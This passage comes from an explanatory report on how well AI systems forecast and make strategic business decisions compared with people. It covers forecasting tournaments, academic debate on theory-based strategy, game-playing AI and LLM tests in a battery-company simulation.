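The sums raised explain this. They ranged from $10 to $481,926, and the two largest went to a finger-worn controller for heavy keyboard users and a modular vacuum cleaner ($428,684). These two products raised 69% of all the money and 78% of the total for the real top five. Anyone who left one of them out of their top five could capture at most about 66% of that total, and anyone who left out both at most 27%. The managers must therefore have had both products in their top five and the best investor exactly one, so the difference of 35 percentage points is due to where a single product was ranked.

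Rank correlation gives an error the same weight anywhere in the ranking. A basketball app raised $10 and a travel app raised $14, and swapping those two lowers a forecaster's score as much as swapping the ring and the vacuum cleaner. The managers made many mistakes among projects like the two apps, where the order has no practical consequence.

An investor who can back only five ventures should care about the money captured, although luck affects this measure much more, because one very successful venture can decide the result. A company that has to sort hundreds of proposals into rough order learns more from the rank correlation. Researchers should choose between the two measures before they see the results, since in this tournament the choice determines whether the managers or the best investor ranks higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the best investor on both measures.

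### Adding the investor to the model

Csaszar and colleagues also averaged the forecasts. The best model and the best investor together reached 0.67, below the model's 0.74 alone. If two forecasts correlate with the outcome at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at r₁₂, an equal mixture of them correlates with the outcome at about

(r₁ + r₂) ÷ √(2 + 2r₁₂).

The investors' rankings correlated with those of the top models at roughly 0.2 to 0.58. With a correlation of 0.58, the formula gives 1.19 ÷ √3.16 ≈ 0.67, the observed figure. With 0.2, it would have given 0.77, and the investor would have improved the forecast. So a weaker forecaster can help a stronger one if the two make different mistakes.

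If the best investor did agree with the model at 0.58, that alone would predict a score of 0.74 × 0.58 ≈ 0.43, close to the actual 0.45. By this rough estimate, the investor knew almost nothing useful that the model lacked. The tournament's design made this likely, because everyone read the same summaries and nobody could call a supplier or meet the founders to find a decisive fact missing from the model.

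Machines gained little from averaging either. In a later test, the researchers ran four models ten times each, and averaging each model's forecasts changed the correlation by close to zero on average. Ten forecasts that correlate with one another at 0.9 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 independent ones. Consistency helped Meehl's formulas, but it also means that a model repeats its errors across runs.

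### A second sample, and the limits of the first

The researchers registered a second round with 26 new projects. This sample was harder because more of the projects had raised almost nothing, but the models' accuracy held up well. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting reached about 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.63. The first round's winner did worse this time, as winners usually do when luck helped them. No people took part, so the second round adds no evidence that models beat investors.

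Models with greater general ability did not reliably forecast better. Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom despite high scores on common tests, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one. Of three standard benchmarks, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, was clearly related to forecasting accuracy. With only 19 models, this is weak evidence at best. A firm that wants an AI forecaster would do better to test several models on the kind of question it needs to forecast.

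The human baseline is the weakest part of the study. The three investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had worked in fields such as banking, consulting or venture capital. The managers earned $7.50 for about fifteen minutes, plus a small chance of a bonus. Neither group's results show how a partner at a successful venture fund would have done. The method also favoured the models, which wrote out an analysis of all 870 pairs while the investors sorted a stack of 30 sheets. GPT-5 also wrote the summaries, and may have left out details a person would have noticed on the original page.

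Kickstarter outcomes are also easier to predict than most strategic outcomes. They were known within weeks and depended on what the public liked. The outcome of an acquisition also depends on whether the buyer can merge two workforces, and rivals may respond to it. Csaszar and colleagues call Kickstarter a "fruit fly" setting and make no claim about harder ones. Their finding is compatible with the view that strategy needs new theories more than forecasts, because nobody in the tournament had to invent a venture. The finding does support using LLMs to screen proposals in a standard format.

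### Models against the best human forecasters

General forecasting tournaments test machines against stronger human forecasters and on many more questions. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

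The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests predictions of events whose outcomes are not yet known. When it started in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every model. By 2025 the best model in the sample, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* These scores correspond to typical misses of 32 and 28 percentage points. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. In November 2025 *AIA Forecaster* described a system whose results were already statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, though on past questions, where the answers may have leaked to the system.

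By July 2026 several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters at predicting future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* ranked a system from Cassi AI first, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system searches for news, breaks each question into smaller ones and combines the forecasts of several models. A test comparing its accuracy with that of the superforecasters found no sign of a difference (p = 0.41). The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results also count as "indistinguishable" by the usual standard, but they leave a fair chance that the two companies' systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters.

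ForecastBench has two kinds of question. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and a database of armed conflicts, and in early results 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on these. It takes "market" questions from prediction platforms, and these more often concern one-off events. In April 2026 superforecasters still clearly led on market questions, scoring 80.3 points to the nearest AI's 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions too.

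Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the dispute, but its main objection is sound. The firm's *Not So Fast* criticizes the benchmark for comparing today's models with superforecasters who last took part in 2024, using an adjustment for the difficulty of different questions. The institute lists the old baseline among its caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The firm's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that new systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the superforecasters' score by chance.

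In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) found a different problem with the market questions, which give forecasters the current market price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, 442 did worse than if they had copied that price. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because about 26 of 527 forecasters only as good as the price would pass a 5% test by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to reliably beating the price, so their near-equal scores may partly reflect that both stayed close to it.

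The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline. It has ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer the same questions as AI systems during the same season. In the spring round the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, and the bots could not see their answers. For a yes-or-no question, the score that compares the two teams is

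100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

using the probabilities that each team gave to the answer that came true. Zero is a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season, and the last column below translates them into probabilities:

| Season | Bot team's score | Bots' equivalent when professionals gave 60% to what happened |
|---|---|---|
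| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 49.1% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). This null result is somewhat informative, unlike one from a handful of decisions, because the range of uncertainty is fairly narrow. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gives a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring round, which had 99 shared questions. In the table's terms, the bots' equivalent is between 57% and 61%. The professionals were closer on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots often won by larger margins, so counting wins alone would have made the professionals look clearly better.

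These results are for teams. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer round, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The bots also varied widely in quality. The ten best, chosen by their performance on other questions, scored within a fraction of a point of the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup in late August 2026. The Cup is open to anyone, and de Neufville calls such results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. A year earlier, he wrote that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since changed his mind, though he now also works with an AI forecasting company. He attributes the models' success to their ability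 to replace judgement with research that no person has time to do. For example, one system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files to answer a single question.

He also notes that top human forecasters already use AI to find information. The human baseline in 2026 may therefore partly reflect AI assistance. That makes it harder to measure what people can do alone, but it brings the comparison closer to the choice a firm faces.

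In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander expected AI to match the best human forecasters within about six months of July. By November, he wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best people on ordinary questions. "Equal" has more support than "beat", since the professionals were still marginally ahead in the latest Metaculus results. Many of the questions concern business and geopolitics. Questions in the spring round included how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. But the overall scores also cover sport, science and the weather, so they don't show that models are level with the best people on wars or mergers in particular.

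People and machines can also make the same mistakes. Alexander reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, top human and machine forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI then solved one. A board that consulted a superforecaster and a model about investing in AI would have received two opinions that agreed but underestimated AI progress.

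### Forecasts that depend on the decision

Leaders usually need to know what will happen if they take a particular action, such as a furniture maker opening shops in Poland. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year before Alexander's November article, and he reports that they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The researchers he spoke to thought that models were still behind the best superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a new test.

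Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose that booms and slumps are equally common, and that firms in an industry make acquisitions in 80% of booms but only 20% of slumps. Profits rise in 70% of booms and 30% of slumps, whether or not a firm buys anything. The chance that profits rise given an acquisition is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%,

and without an acquisition it is

0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%.

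A forecaster who gives exactly these numbers will be perfectly calibrated, but the acquisition has no effect, so a board that reads the difference between them as the benefit of buying will be wrong. The board needs a causal forecast, which compares buying with not buying under the same conditions.

Alexander describes one way to use AI to estimate the effect of a decision. A model can forecast many combinations of circumstances separately, such as buying in a boom and not buying in a boom, and then compare those that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel but feasible for a model. At least one company tries something similar, though no study has shown how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to find out using Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can repeatedly reload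 a saved game, change one decision and play on. This lets them observe the counterfactual, which isn't possible with real decisions, and score the forecast against it.

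## Is there more to strategy than prediction?

If machines forecast about as well as the best people, it matters how much of strategy is forecasting. Some scholars treat strategy as a large prediction problem, because a leader who knew what every option would bring would only have to pick the best one. Others think this view leaves out most of what strategists do. They argue that valuable strategies rest on new theories that past data do not support, that the odds are sometimes unknowable, that executives know much that nobody has written down, and that a person must set the goals and answer for the result. Both camps contributed to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, a debate in the March 2026 issue of the journal *Strategy Science*.

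### Theories that go beyond the data

Teppo Felin and Todd Zenger set out the theory-based view of strategy in 2017. On this view, a firm creates value by acting on its own theory of how to bring about something that does not yet exist. The firm uses the theory to identify which problems to solve and which experiments to run. Rivals who do not share the theory undervalue the resources it requires, so the firm can buy those resources cheaply.

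Felin and Holweg (2024) use this view to argue against leaving strategy to AI. A good forecaster matches beliefs to evidence, but founders of something new often believe more than the evidence supports, then go out and produce the missing evidence. Felin and Holweg call this mismatch "data-belief asymmetry". They think LLMs are incapable of it because a model treats as true whatever its training text repeats most often. They imagine an LLM trained on everything written by 1633, the year the Church tried Galileo. Nearly all of that text puts the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model's answers would describe Galileo as deluded. They would be more favourable to astrology, which the astronomer Tycho Brahe had defended in print.

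The broadest version of this claim, that LLMs produce new knowledge only by fluke, is empirical and has turned out to be false. As Alexander reports, AI solved one of the Millennium Problems in 2026, and no training text contained the answer. But mathematicians can check a proof without a firm first having to spend money on it, as it must to test a theory about customers. Felin and Holweg, who were writing about the models of 2024, may still be right about theories of that kind.

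In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Felin cites Bonelli's finding that venture capitalists who adopted machine-learning tools invested more in start-ups that resembled past successes, and less often in the unusual ones that became rare, huge winners. This is the best support for Felin's argument, since a few winners account for most venture returns. But a tool that learned from past deals may fail in ways that an LLM, which can read a description of something new, does not. Felin also cites Gius, who found that disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a start-up's success. Felin concludes that value lies where crowds disagree. But if disagreement predicts success across many start-ups, a machine can use it like any other statistical pattern.

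Researchers at the University of Zurich have built something close to the imaginary model of 1633. They trained their Ranke-4B models only on texts published before cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Felin writes that such models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and produce no new theories, but he gives no scores, and the models are small by current standards. A better test would give a full-sized model with an early cutoff a list of unpopular theories from its own period, some right and some wrong. If the model told the right ones from the wrong ones better than experts of the time did, that would be strong evidence against Felin and Holweg's argument.

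People may not supply the new theories either. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) models competition between AI systems that learn from feedback. In this model, the market settles into a stable pattern and innovation stops. Managers can restart innovation by reframing the problem, but they rationally choose not to when the existing pattern is profitable enough.

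### The Wright brothers' bet

Felin and Holweg's main example is the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers who pursued powered flight when most of the evidence seemed to be against it. People had tried and failed to fly for centuries. The geologist Joseph LeConte argued in 1888 that no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly. The glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896, and Samuel Langley's aircraft failed publicly in 1903. *The New York Times* then estimated that success would take between one and ten million years, but the Wrights flew that December.

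The Wright brothers' theory divided flight into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. They also used it to decide which data mattered. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, while the Wrights studied how birds position their wings to turn. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel they had built, and concluded that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high.

Suppose a careful forecaster in 1899 knew of 100 serious attempts at powered flight, all failures. A standard rule for such records adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the next attempt's chance of success at 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. Even though failure is likely, the attempt is worth making if success would pay more than 100 times what the attempt costs. Gliders and wind tunnels were cheap, and results from them would change the forecast. If controlled glides were 20 times as likely with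 a workable design as with an unworkable one, achieving them would raise the chance from 1% to about 17%.

Felin and Holweg write that no rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight. But a Bayesian who gives an idea a 1% chance can still choose to test it, so the Wright brothers did not need to believe more than the evidence supported. Perhaps few people test ideas they rate at 1%. If so, overconfidence can be useful, as Rosenzweig also argued.

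The evidence was also less one-sided than the example suggests. Lilienthal had made many successful glides before his fatal crash, and one of Langley's unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile in 1896. Karim Lakhani of Harvard, who argues the other side in *Can AI Do Strategy?*, notes that the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research.

The larger problem is that Felin and Holweg chose the example opportunistically, as they admit. They also admit that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is a delusion or merely ahead of its time. Lilienthal and Langley had theories and ran experiments too. If 1,000 founders each pursue an idea with a 1% chance of success, about 10 will succeed. Biographers will praise those 10 for their stubbornness, but hardly anyone will hear of the other 990, who were just as stubborn. Nobody knows how many such bets there were, so the Wrights'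 success cannot show that holding out against the evidence is a good policy. To find out, researchers would have to record many bets before the results came in.

Still, no forecast would have produced the aircraft. Somebody had to think of the design before anyone could put a probability on it.

### Can a wide search replace a theory?

Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers behind the Kickstarter tournament, thinks that machines can come up with the options as well. The economist Herbert Simon called human reasoning "bounded" because people have limited attention, memory and computing power. *Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that AI loosens these limits, which Csaszar calls "unbounding rationality", because machines can consider more factors, examine more options and combine more points of view. One AI agent might propose a plan while a second attacks it and two others play the competitors and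 the customers. Csaszar and colleagues add that machines are more consistent than people, and cite a study in which MBA students who considered more factors were better at predicting which Kickstarter ventures would succeed.

The boldest part of the argument concerns search. Chess programs beat people by combining a fairly rough evaluation of each position with a search through billions of moves, and Csaszar expects something similar for business models. A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the true values of possible strategies follow a bell curve, and a judge's ratings correlate with those values at *r*. If the judge picks the top-rated of *N* options, the pick is on average

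r × m

standard deviations better than a typical option, where *m* is the average size of the largest of *N* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 10 options *m* is 1.54, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. A person who rates 10 options with a correlation of 0.45 gains 0.69. A machine that rates 1,000 options with a correlation of only 0.2 gains 0.65, almost as much with less than half the accuracy.

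The same formula shows where Felin's objection applies. If ratings learned from past strategies don't predict how new ones perform, *r* is zero and so is the gain, however many options the machine examines. The search also doesn't help if the best strategy contains an element that is not in the set. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well machine ratings of unusual strategies match the strategies' later results, which researchers could measure.

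One study gives each side some support. According to the introductory essay to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam asked people and eight LLMs to match analogies to business problems. People often overlooked valid analogies but rarely misapplied one. The LLMs missed few valid analogies but often suggested false ones, so someone still had to separate the valid from the false.

Even an accurate machine gives a firm no advantage over rivals that use the same one. Csaszar replies that internet access was spreading widely in 1995, yet only a few firms, such as Amazon, used it to build lasting advantages. This example supports Felin at least as much, because those firms got ahead through their ideas for using a shared tool.

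### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. An insurer knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but a firm launching the first product of its kind has no such data. An estimate that the launch has a 63% chance of success may therefore mean nothing, whether it comes from a machine or the chief executive. Knightian uncertainty is an argument against forecasting in general, and it favours people over machines only if people have some better way to choose than forecasting.

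A decision may also require less than an exact probability. Suppose the furniture maker would earn $30 million from Polish shops if demand is strong and lose $20 million if it is weak, while licensing the brand would earn $8 million or $2 million. With *p* as the chance of strong demand, the shops have the higher expected value when

30p − 20(1 − p) > 8p + 2(1 − p),

which means when *p* is above 50%. The board only has to know which side of 50% it is on. But the calculation is no help if nobody has thought of a third possibility, such as a ban on foreign-owned shops.

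Decisions can be unusual to different degrees. Every acquisition is different, but there have been thousands. Kumar and colleagues, whose paper appears in the same issue as *Can AI Do Strategy?*, found that machine-learning models trained on past data could beat human decision-makers at predicting how the stock market would react to an acquisition. However, predicting that reaction is very different from predicting how the acquisition will eventually turn out.

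Forecasting tournaments suggest that the probabilities people and machines state for one-off events carry information, at least for events in the coming months. Researchers can test this without settling the philosophical question of whether such events have true probabilities. To test Knight's claim where it is strongest, they could have experts mark the questions they consider unprecedented before anyone knows the answers. If forecasts on those questions were more accurate than giving every answer equal probability, the claim would be much weaker.

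No such test can include events that nobody thought to ask about. Weiser and von Krogh, in *Artificial intelligence and radical uncertainty*, suggest that AI could help by scanning a firm's surroundings and alerting it to new issues. They propose a framework but don't test it in an experiment.

### What nobody wrote down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words, such as a negotiator's sense that the other side is about to give way. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Mari Sako of Oxford argues that the last step of professional work, deciding what to do in a particular case and doing it, is the hardest to automate because it relies on tacit knowledge. She adds that passing exams is poor evidence of this ability, because exams supply the problem that a professional would have to formulate.

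Machines have learned much that nobody could write down as rules. LLMs, for instance, learned to write prose from examples. But a model has no access to facts that nobody has recorded. A manager walking through a factory may notice that the foremen distrust the new owner, even if no document mentions it. The sociologist James Evans, another participant in the debate, thinks people are still better at picking up such cues because they are physically there.

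A chief executive hired from outside also lacks these facts, at least at first, and impressions from a factory visit can mislead. Researchers could test whether visits help by comparing the forecasts of managers who visited a company with those of equally experienced managers, and of machines, that only read the file. If the visitors' forecasts were no better, the argument from tacit knowledge would fail for that kind of decision.

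### Setting goals and answering for results

A board with a forecast of profits and job losses still has to decide how much profit a job is worth. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argues in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that firms refine their goals while they plan, so people have to keep checking that the machine's assumptions match what they want. Jemielniak goes further in *The Optimization Trap*, arguing that AI often makes an organisation's decisions less rational even as it improves predictions, because people mistake success at a narrow task for success overall.

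These claims are empirical, and they would be wrong if firms that set their goals at the start and left the rest to a machine were later as satisfied with their decisions as firms that stayed involved. The demand that a person answer for the result is moral and legal, so no finding about decision quality could refute it. But it is not evidence that people choose better, since a chief executive can take full responsibility for a choice that a machine made.

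The introductory essay to *Can AI Do Strategy?* treats accountability as one of four conditions for letting AI decide. Firms also need frequent feedback, a limit on possible losses, and a goal they can state precisely without leading the machine to optimise the measure rather than the goal itself. Share trading meets these conditions fairly well, while buying a company meets hardly any of them. Once algorithms had shown better measured results in trading, competition quickly pushed firms to hand those decisions over.

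### When does machine advice need authority behind it?

A correct recommendation helps only if people follow it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models this problem mathematically, building on Van den Steen's theory of strategy. In the model, a project consists of several decisions, each with its own manager. A decision can add value by suiting the outside world or by fitting the other decisions. The strategist, who may be a person or an AI, can either impose a choice on a manager or only recommend it.

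Let *s* be the chance that the strategist is right, *m* the chance that the manager is right, and *a* the chance that the manager follows advice. If the strategist has control, the decision is right with probability *s*. With advice alone, the probability is

a × s + (1 − a) × m.

Control therefore adds (1 − a) × (s − m), which shrinks to nothing as managers become more willing to follow advice. The first three rows below are numbers Gans chose as illustrations, and the rest follow from the formula:

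| | Supply chain | Entering a new market |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 90% | 70% |
| Manager is right | 80% | 60% |
| Manager follows the AI's advice | 85% | 40% |
| Decision is right with advice alone | 88.5% | 64% |
| Decision is right with AI in control | 90% | 70% |
| Gain from control | 1.5 points | 6 points |

Gans's own figures for the value of control come from a longer formula and contain an arithmetic error (0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 is 0.32, not 0.16), but they show the same pattern. Supply chains produce plenty of data, so managers can see that the AI's advice is good and mostly follow it without being required to. An AI strategist therefore needs the least formal authority where its analysis is strongest. Control also adds little where data are very scarce, because the AI then has little to offer. It adds the most between these extremes, where the advice is already good but does not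 yet convince people. On market entry, Gans's human strategist is right 80% of the time and persuades managers 80% of the time, so the human achieves more with advice alone (76%) than the AI does with full control.

In the model, strategy involves making choices fit together as well as predicting which choice is best on its own. A strategist who knows less about shop design than the design manager can still raise revenue by making the design fit the chosen market.

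Gans assumes that machines are weaker at market entry and does not test it. He acknowledges that the contrast between analytical machines and intuitive people rests on stereotypes. He also assumes that managers follow AI more readily where it is more accurate. If fluent advice persuades them regardless, the same formula gives a worrying result. Suppose an AI is right 50% of the time, and managers who would have been right 60% of the time follow it in 85% of cases. Their decisions are then right only

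0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.6 ≈ 52%

of the time, although the AI has no formal authority at all.

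## Who decides better in games and business simulations?

Gans had to assume how often an AI strategist is right. Games and simulations let researchers measure this, because choices produce a score within hours and anyone can replay the same situation. Machines now beat the best people at chess, Go and several games with hidden information. In simulated companies, they beat some people and lose to others, and the ranking depends on what counts as success.

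### Games with fixed rules

The computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players, by four games to one in 2016. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, became the first human to win a series against the program KataGo in July 2026. He started each game with a two-stone advantage, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), so his win is weak evidence that people are catching up. The advantage gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game, and he still lost the first of the three games.

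In chess and Go both players see the whole board, whereas business rivals and enemy commanders hide their plans. The board game Stratego is closer to real conflict in this respect. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and learns what an enemy piece is only when two pieces fight. The best move is hard to define in such a game because a bluff, for example, works only if the player doesn't bluff too often.

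*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego by playing against itself. One neural network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and another estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program samples plausible arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays out candidate moves in each, and gives more weight to the moves that did best.

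Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, played 20 games against Ataraxos over three weeks, with a $100 bonus for each win. He won one, drew four and lost 15. If the two were equally strong, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games in only about one in 3,900 such series. The games weren't fully independent, because Niemeijer could adapt to the program as he learned about it, but this should have helped him, since Ataraxos could not adapt to him. *Nature* published the result in 2026.

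Programs have also beaten leading players at other games with hidden information. *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) presents the first superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that its program beat the two strongest human players of Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

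Like strategic decisions, these games have opponents who respond, moves that depend on one another and commitments that a player can't take back. But the rules define the legal moves and what counts as winning, so nobody has to frame the problem or choose a goal. Players can also practise as much as they like, whereas the furniture maker will enter Poland only once. Ataraxos played 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). A person playing ten games a day would need about 45,000 years to match that.

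Sokota and colleagues conclude that their method brings practical AI within reach for many strategic problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed". Nobody has such a simulator for the Polish furniture market, for example, but an LLM can give advice without one. A fair test of LLMs as strategists should therefore use a business situation they have not practised.

### The battery company

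Allen and McDonald published the most detailed test of this kind in March 2026. In the Back Bay Battery exercise, the player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years. At the start, an established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue, and a new type, the supercapacitor, brings in the rest. Each year the player enters 14 numbers, seven for each type: a sales forecast, a price, and research spending on five kinds of improvement.

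The decisions constrain one another. The simulation caps research spending at 3% of forecast revenue, so an optimistic forecast allows more research but is easier to miss. Around the fourth year, cheap foreign competition cuts sales of the old batteries whatever the player does. Supercapacitors need several years of steady, focused research before customers want them, but sales can then grow very fast. A player who ignores them can earn high profits for eight years but ends with a shrinking company, while one who spends too much on them too early runs out of the profits that fund the research.

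Allen and McDonald tested 34 LLMs, 21 proprietary and 13 open-source. A program gave each model the same data that human players see, entered the model's numbers and advanced the simulation to the next year. The human baseline was 249 second-year MBA students at a leading American university, who played between 2018 and 2025. They counted only each student's first full attempt, which usually took one to two hours.

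Many business schools use this exercise, so a model might have already read how to win it. This test flaw, in which a model has already seen the answer or clues to it, is called leakage. To guard against it, the researchers rewrote the briefing and replaced every name that could identify the exercise. The company became "EnergyCo", and the supercapacitor became the "Quantum Storage Cell". They also asked six models how to win the exercise. Four gave detailed and consistent descriptions when asked about it by its real name, but none of the six gave useful advice about "EnergyCo".

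That check shows only that the new name alone doesn't prompt the models to recall the solution. During the test they saw the whole scenario, with its two technologies, three groups of customers and yearly research budget, so a model could still have recognised it. Allen and McDonald reply that any remaining leakage would affect the general level of scores more than the differences between models, but the comparison with students depends on that general level.

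The early models, such as GPT-3.5, scored far below the students. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and all four beat the student average. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below that average, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 later in 2025. The open-source models generally did much worse than the proprietary ones.

Allen and McDonald describe this as a decline in the newest models, but release dates explain it only partly. The tested versions of o3 and o4-mini are both dated 16 April 2025, yet one scored above the student average and the other below it. Claude Sonnet 4, which beat the students, is dated a month later. Size and training may therefore matter more than age. The weaker models all tended to avoid spending on the new technology. In one run, for example, GPT-5 paused all research on it, citing "long lead times and poor fit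 with current market requirements".

The student average is also a modest and imprecise benchmark. The students' total profit averaged $62 million, and the published standard error implies a standard deviation of about $80 million, so many students did far better or far worse. They played at home, and the researchers can't rule out that some of the later students used ChatGPT despite being told not to. The students were also taking a course on innovation and disruption, which probably led them to expect that the new technology would matter, a hint the models didn't get.

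### What the score rewards

To build their composite score from total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology, Allen and McDonald put each result on a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula

(result − worst result) ÷ (best result − worst result),

and then take the average, so each counts for a third. They subtract the final-year revenue from the new technology from total revenue to avoid counting it twice.

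Neither the students nor the models were told about this score. The exercise deliberately doesn't specify whether to pursue profit, revenue or growth in the new technology, and the standard prompt only asked the models to make "the requested strategic decisions for the upcoming year". The score therefore partly measures whether a player happened to pursue the goals the researchers chose to score.

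An example with invented scores shows how much this can matter. The first player concentrates on the old business and the second invests in both:

| | Profit specialist | Balanced player |
|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Total revenue | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Final-year revenue from the new technology | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Composite with equal weights | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Composite with 60% on profit, 20% on each of the others | 0.64 | 0.54 |

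With equal weights the balanced player wins, and with more weight on profit the specialist does. If *w* is the weight on profit and the other two results share the rest equally, the specialist is ahead when

0.90w + 0.25(1 − w) > 0.50w + 0.60(1 − w),

which means when *w* is above about 47%. Owners who plan to sell the company for its cash might well choose such a weight, and a family that wants to pass it on might not.

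Equal weights also favour growth, which counts twice because two of the three parts of the score largely measure it. Among the models, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology correlate at 0.76, while profit correlates with that final-year revenue at only 0.20. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned relatively high profits and fell behind mostly on the two revenue measures.

The 0-to-1 scale also weights the measures, though less visibly. Suppose two players earn $100 million and $150 million. If profits in the data range from $50 million to $250 million, the gap between them is 0.25 on the scale. Adding a player who loses $750 million widens the range to $1 billion and shrinks the gap to 0.05. Profit's stated weight is still a third, but it now does much less to separate these two players.

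Allen and McDonald warn that the score is sensitive to its weights and should be read alongside the three separate results. They also tested whether the weaker models had assumed that profit was the goal. They used a second prompt to tell the models to maximise revenue from the new technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved slightly but still scored below the lighter models with the original prompt, while o3-mini did much worse because it neglected the core business and lost its job early.

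This suggests that misunderstanding the goal wasn't the weaker models' only problem. But the second prompt didn't state the composite either. A cleaner test would give every player, human or machine, the exact scoring rule. Any remaining gap would then reflect how well the players pursued the goal, since none of them would have to guess it.

### Getting fired

The simulation also ends a run early, by firing the player, if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any one year, sales stay more than 20% short for more than three years, or the business loses money three years running. A player fired after five years collects no revenue for the last three. The weaker models' revenue was low partly because they were fired early, though it was also relatively low in the years they survived.

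To separate the two effects, the researchers ran the models again without dismissals. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits but did poorly in the new technology, so the dismissal rules don't explain that weakness. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, now came first, and o3-mini did noticeably worse. In the main test, o3-mini had often succeeded because its cautious pricing kept it in the job, not because it invested boldly in supercapacitors.

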